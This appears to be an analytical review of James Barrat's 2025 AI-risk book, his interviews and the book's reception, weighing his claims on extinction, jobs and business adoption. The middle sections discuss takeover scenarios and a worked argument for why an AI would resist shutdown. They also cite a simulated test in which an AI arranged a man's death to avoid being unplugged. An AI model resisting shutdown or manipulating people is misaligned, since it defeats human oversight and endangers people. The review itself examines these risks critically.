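Barrat gave no probability of extinction in his WXXI interview or in his summary of the 2025 book. He may have given one in his hour-long podcast with Byford, which has no transcript. Taken literally, his statement that he doesn't think "we're going to make it" implies a chance of survival below 50 percent, though "make it" could also mean staying in control. The two figures in the WXXI interview came from the host, Evan Dawson, who attributed a 2 percent risk of extinction to Sam Altman and a 25 percent risk to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. StationLM's *The Last Invention*, a set of podcast notes, describes Amodei's 25 percent as the chance of AI going "really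 badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

Other people have made forecasts that are easier to check. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a departing Anthropic safety researcher gave this probability for the next ten years. Anyone can score the forecast only if people survive the decade, in which case a probability of exactly 10 percent will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01.

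People can believe AI is dangerous without sharing Barrat's pessimism. Gary Marcus, for example, endorsed his 2025 book, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026) he dismissed extinction within a few years as a fantasy that distracts from real harms.

### How it might happen

When a WXXI listener asked how AI would destroy civilisation, Barrat said a superintelligence competing with people for resources might cut off their electricity, use weapons they don't understand, or convert the planet's matter into something more useful to it. It might also manipulate people psychologically, which he thinks chatbots and social media already do. In his summary of the book, he adds dangers that could arise without an AI turning against people, such as automated weapons that escalate a war and authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance.

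Two more listeners found weaknesses in the resource argument. One asked why an AI that resists being turned off would shut down the power grid. Barrat replied that it would first find another source of energy, and when he couldn't suggest one he said, "It just will." The other asked whether an AI that used up the Earth's resources would destroy itself. Barrat answered that a machine a thousand times more intelligent would have "a thousand times better foresight". Both replies relied on the thousandfold multiplier, which nobody can measure and which he could use to answer almost any objection. Someone who expects a machine only somewhat more capable than people would still need an explanation of how it would get its power.

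### The case for the drives

A superintelligence would do these things only if it wanted to gain resources and avoid shutdown. On WXXI, Barrat treated both as settled because, he said, Omohundro "proved" them mathematically and experiments have since confirmed them. He was more careful in 2013, when he wrote that AI theorists "propose" it is possible to determine an AI's drives.

In the economic theory Omohundro used, a rational agent gives every outcome a value and chooses the action with the highest average value. Suppose an AI scores 1 for reaching its goal and 0 for failing. It succeeds 90 percent of the time if left running and never if switched off. If resisting shutdown works half the time, resisting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and complying is worth 0. The AI therefore resists, whether its goal is to play chess or cure cancer.

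But the result depends on the assumptions. If the designers also award 0.9 for complying with a shutdown order, complying is worth twice as much as resisting. They would have to set the number carefully, because an AI that scored more for shutting down than for working would have a reason to provoke the order. A chess program that can only choose among legal moves has no way to resist, whatever it would gain. The mathematics shows that many simple goals naturally lead to self-protection and that designers can't ignore it, but it does not prove that every advanced AI will protect itself, least of all one that learned its behaviour from examples and never received a goal in this form.

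In his review, Peter also questioned how literally a superintelligence would take its goals. Software clever enough to take over the world, he suggested, might also be clever enough to work out what its makers had meant. He could imagine it going either way, and complained that Barrat, like many others, had jumped to the conclusion that suited him. Barrat could correctly reply that understanding what people want is different from caring about it, but that leaves open what a particular AI would care about.

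Barrat cited experiments by Anthropic and others as evidence, including a simulated test in which an AI arranged the death of a man who planned to unplug it. He called this a nightmare story that was real, although nobody was in danger. Such tests can show that a model will sometimes protect itself in a situation designed to prompt that behavior, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or whether it has a lasting drive to survive.

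### A halt, inspectors and China

Barrat told WXXI, "If I were king, I would say unplug it." He would take AI away from children, sensitive infrastructure and the internet, and fund an enormous safety research programme, which he compared to the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos. These measures go well beyond the "strong oversight, regulations, and a commitment to transparency" that he recommended in his 2025 summary.

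He would keep the halt in place until AI had an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He said that nobody can start up a nuclear power plant without the agency's approval, but national regulators give that approval. The IAEA's inspectors mainly check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An agency modelled on it would therefore verify promises governments had already made, so governments would first have to agree on what to forbid. Inspectors would probably need to track chips and data centres, because software is much easier to copy and hide than plutonium.

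Another listener objected that China, Russia and the intelligence services would carry on regardless. Barrat answered that China presumably wants to survive too, and that he doesn't think its AI is very good. But if Chinese companies are far behind, a joint halt would preserve America's lead, so China would have less reason to agree.

Barrat also borrows the ethicist Wendell Wallach's idea that people may need a "chastening accident", one bad enough to frighten them into acting but not bad enough to wipe them out. He doubts that AI will cause one because he expects its failures to be "terminal". That follows if superintelligence arrives within days. If takeoff lasts years, there will probably be several such accidents, and time to negotiate a treaty after the first.

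## The book's nearer-term claims and its reviews

The 2025 book and its publicity include claims about jobs, business and the weaknesses of current AI, and there is already evidence on all of these. Nobody can yet check whether Barrat is right about human survival.

### Jobs

In the Big Think excerpt, Barrat gives no numbers for his own predictions about work. He writes that over the next five years, managers will recapture income from many employees who write reports, translate, do legal research, answer customers or write programs. He also doubts that people have "many decades" to preserve a role for themselves. He describes layoffs in March 2024 as recent, so the five years probably end in 2029.

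The staffing firm Adecco polled executives at large organisations, and 41 percent expected AI to reduce their workforce within five years. Economists at Goldman Sachs had warned that generative AI could remove or drastically affect up to 300 million jobs worldwide. Barrat writes that the Adecco poll indicates Goldman's forecast could come true in the next five years. The poll can't support that, because an executive who expects to cut one job in a hundred counts towards the 41 percent just as much as one who expects to cut half. The five-year deadline for 300 million jobs is therefore Barrat's own, although he wrote only that the forecast "could" come true by then, so he wouldn't be strictly wrong if it didn't.

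Three hundred million jobs in five years would average 5 million a month. The United States has about a twentieth of the world's workers, so its share would be around 250,000 a month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. The comparison is a little unfair to Barrat, since a job can change drastically without disappearing, but the first figure is more than twenty times the second.

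Barrat also treats the 260,000 technology jobs lost in 2023 as an early result of the AI revolution. Yet Lichtenberg reports that companies blamed AI for only 208,000 layoffs, across all industries, between May 2023 and October 2026, so most of the 2023 cuts probably had other causes. The 208,000 figure leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled, and it may include layoffs for which AI was just a convenient excuse. The count also varies widely by month, with employers citing AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October.

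The US Census Bureau has asked businesses whether AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease, and 95.7 percent no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers had been almost the same two years earlier. AI had taken over some employees' tasks at only about a tenth of the businesses using it, but among these, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent.

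Barrat was much better at naming the occupations. He wrote that chatbots and image generators had already replaced people "from graphic designers to customer service representatives", and Goldman now sees AI reducing employment in graphic design, customer service, marketing and some technology jobs. Unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for all technology workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Goldman's Sarah Dong describing the effect as "increasingly visible in recent months", although the bank's August research had found it only in a narrow set of industries and workers.

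The small totals may also be a poor guide to later losses. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, and that Goldman expects them to do so again. If that is right, three years of modest losses during an expansion are weak evidence against Barrat. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, so a downturn may test his forecast before its deadline.

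Barrat quotes two studies that give opposite answers on whether AI will create as many jobs as it destroys. The Brookings Institution's figures for the United States imply a net gain of about 100,000 jobs by 2030. McKinsey's global figures imply a net loss of between 270 million and 570 million, if the low estimate of jobs created is paired with the low estimate of jobs lost, and the high with the high. Barrat finds it "not apparent" that AI will create new employment. It has created some so far, mostly on building sites. Goldman estimates that construction employment exposed to data centres has grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction. That work ends when the buildings are finished, and few people in fields such as graphic design will benefit from it.

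In the slow disaster scenario, people lose political influence because nobody needs their labour. The 2026 figures are far from showing this.

### Use in business

According to the publisher's copy for the audiobook, "only about 5 percent of US businesses" use AI because businesses are "aware of its failings." If so few businesses used it, AI was unlikely to be replacing workers on a large scale.

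In December 2026 the figure was 25 percent. Both numbers appear to come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, but they don't establish a fivefold rise, because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025. It had been asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and it began to ask about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers things like marketing and accounts.

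| Date | What the Census Bureau asked about | Businesses using AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% | Tabarrok |
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% | EIG |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% | EIG |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% | EIG |
| Late 2026 | Any business function | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |

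On the old wording, the share had reached 10 percent by September 2025, the month the book came out, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts the growth over the year to that September at 3.9 percentage points, or 68 percent, which implies a starting share of about 5.7 percent. The copy's figure was therefore roughly right for 2024, when Barrat was probably writing, but only about half the share at publication.

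Under the new wording, the share grew by a factor of 1.45, from 17.3 to 25.0 percent. If the old measure had grown at the same rate, it would be about 14 percent in 2026, nearly three times the figure in the copy rather than five times. This estimate is rough because the new wording affected some industries far more than others. Allen found that it raised reported use by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing.

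Counting businesses also understates how common AI is among workers. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employ more than half the workforce and use AI the most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. In another survey that Allen cites, 41 percent of workers had used generative AI for work by November 2025.

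The phrase "aware of its failings" is harder to defend than the number. The copy gives no evidence that businesses avoided AI because they knew it made mistakes. Some, such as a plumber with two employees, may have had no use for it.

### Common sense

In his summary of the book, Barrat discusses an AI that eliminates cancer by eliminating people, and writes that common sense "is not something AI has ever demonstrated". He also warns that chatbots invent facts, and illustrates this with a made-up Stanford study about chocolate and memory.

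*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote the questions in families of four close variants. They deliberately targeted weak spots by building each family around a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in at least one of four attempts.

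The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent, so they failed about one family in seven. Small error rates add up quickly, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time and makes random mistakes will get four answers in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The weaker models did far worse, and one scored only 18.6 percent on the stricter measure.

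"Ever" is a strong word, and models that answer nearly all such questions correctly have surely shown some common sense. But these models are from late 2026, so the results don't prove that Barrat was wrong about those of 2025. The exam is also a poor test of what he meant. Only 16 of its 544 questions come under common sense and physical reasoning, which covers things like gravity and whether objects still exist when out of sight. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts mugs might still understand that someone who wants to end cancer doesn't want to kill the patients.

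Barrat could have used the same evidence to make a better claim, that AI has common sense but doesn't always apply it. An error rate of one in seven is a minor problem when a person checks each answer, but a serious one when a system runs a power grid.

### What reviewers thought

The book received short, mixed reviews in the trade press, which mainly advises bookshops and librarians on what to buy. Publishers Weekly called it a "bleak survey" that offers few alternative perspectives and "frightens more than it convinces". Kirkus Reviews (2025) recommended it as a "thought-provoking introduction" and praised its plentiful notes. East Carolina University's library catalogue lists the references as running from pages 271 to 307.

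Both verdicts could be fair, since a reader can follow up Barrat's sources and still notice that most of them agree with him. The Publishers Weekly reviewer may have read in a hurry, though. The reviewer writes that Barrat grants that "language learning machines" (presumably large language models) are transparent, but Barrat calls generative AI a black box in his own summary.

Library Journal ran a notice of the book on page 107 of its 1 June 2025 issue, according to the retailer Past Forward, but the text is not free online. Adam Ford of the website SciFuture recommended the book, though he wanted more on how people might shape an AI's values. He had also supplied an endorsement for it, so he was not a neutral judge. No major newspaper seems to have reviewed the book, and no AI researcher seems to have done so at any length.

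By March 2026 the book had 148 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.5 out of 5. Half the raters gave it four or five stars, and only two gave it one. Of the thirty written reviews on the page, nine complain about repetition. Debra, who gave the information five stars, thought Barrat could have cut a third of the text, and Diane Hernandez would have preferred a long magazine article. Richard Derus suspected that the repetition came from documentary films, where repeating a point helps viewers remember it. At least fourteen of the thirty reviewers had received free advance copies, so they may differ from readers who bought the book.

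Several reviewers also found the book one-sided. Hernandez counted one chapter of thirteen on the benefits of AI. The most technical objections came from a reader named WiseB, who called the book excellent "as societal warning literature" but unreliable as an analysis of current systems. WiseB thought, among other things, that Barrat treated generative AI as partly autonomous and overestimated recursive self-improvement. Others liked the book's directness. Lisa Timpf found it entertaining and easy to follow, while Erin Clemence found it dry but persuasive.

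Debra and Matt Kelland both worried that the book would soon be out of date, so Debra advised people to read it at once. The 5 percent figure for business use was already out of date before the book went on sale. The remark about common sense is now outdated too, at least as Barrat worded it. But his jobs prediction has about three years left to come true, and a recession could make it look better than it does now. In general, his descriptions of what AI is like have dated faster than his arguments about its future, which depend much less on any particular model.

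### Endorsements

The publisher's endorsements are far warmer than the reviews. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy called the book "rigorous and systematic", and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who co-founded two organisations that study catastrophic risks, thought it would help tell the public what people in AI laboratories already know. Some endorsers had a stake in the book's ideas. Steve Omohundro came up with the idea of basic AI drives, and Wendell Wallach came up with the "chastening accident" that Barrat borrows.

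The book's endorsers don't all share Barrat's conclusions. Omohundro wrote that he believes the problems in the book have solutions, which Barrat does not now claim. Gary Marcus allowed that AGI might be decades away. Wallach credited Barrat with concluding that the threat is real but didn't quite say that he agreed. The endorsements are good evidence that informed people consider the subject urgent, but they don't show that any of these people accept Barrat's forecasts.

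### The reception in 2013

*Our Final Invention* was better received, though many of the people who praised it were already close to the subject. Two of its endorsers, Michael Vassar and Luke Muehlhauser, had both led Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Vassar called the book "A Silent Spring for the twenty-first century", after Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. The technology site io9 said its readers "must read" it, and Kirkus Reviews (2013) called it a thoughtful account of the worries of a minority of AI experts.

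Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote the most useful review, for Scientific American's blog network. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to Yudkowsky's institute. Baum thought both newcomers and experts would learn from the book, and he especially liked the interviews, which he thought gave insight into the people behind AI that was available nowhere else. He also welcomed the book as an answer to Kurzweil, whose optimism he considered dangerous. His main criticism was that only about half a chapter dealt with what anyone could do. He was less sure than Barrat that AI would be so transformative, but argued that even a small chance of disaster deserved serious attention.

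This first book also drew complaints of one-sidedness. Peter thought Barrat was "insufficiently curious" about why so many experts disagreed with him, and predicted that he would change the minds of few people who already had an opinion. Peter also attacked the book's claims about takeoff speed. John asked, "Confirmation bias anyone?" and listed passages in which Barrat repeated his conclusion.

Repetition mattered less in 2013, when the warning was new and Baum wrote that AGI was "essentially never in the news". In June 2025, Kelland complained that people sounded the alarm online every day, and that even someone with a passing interest in AI would find very little new in the book.
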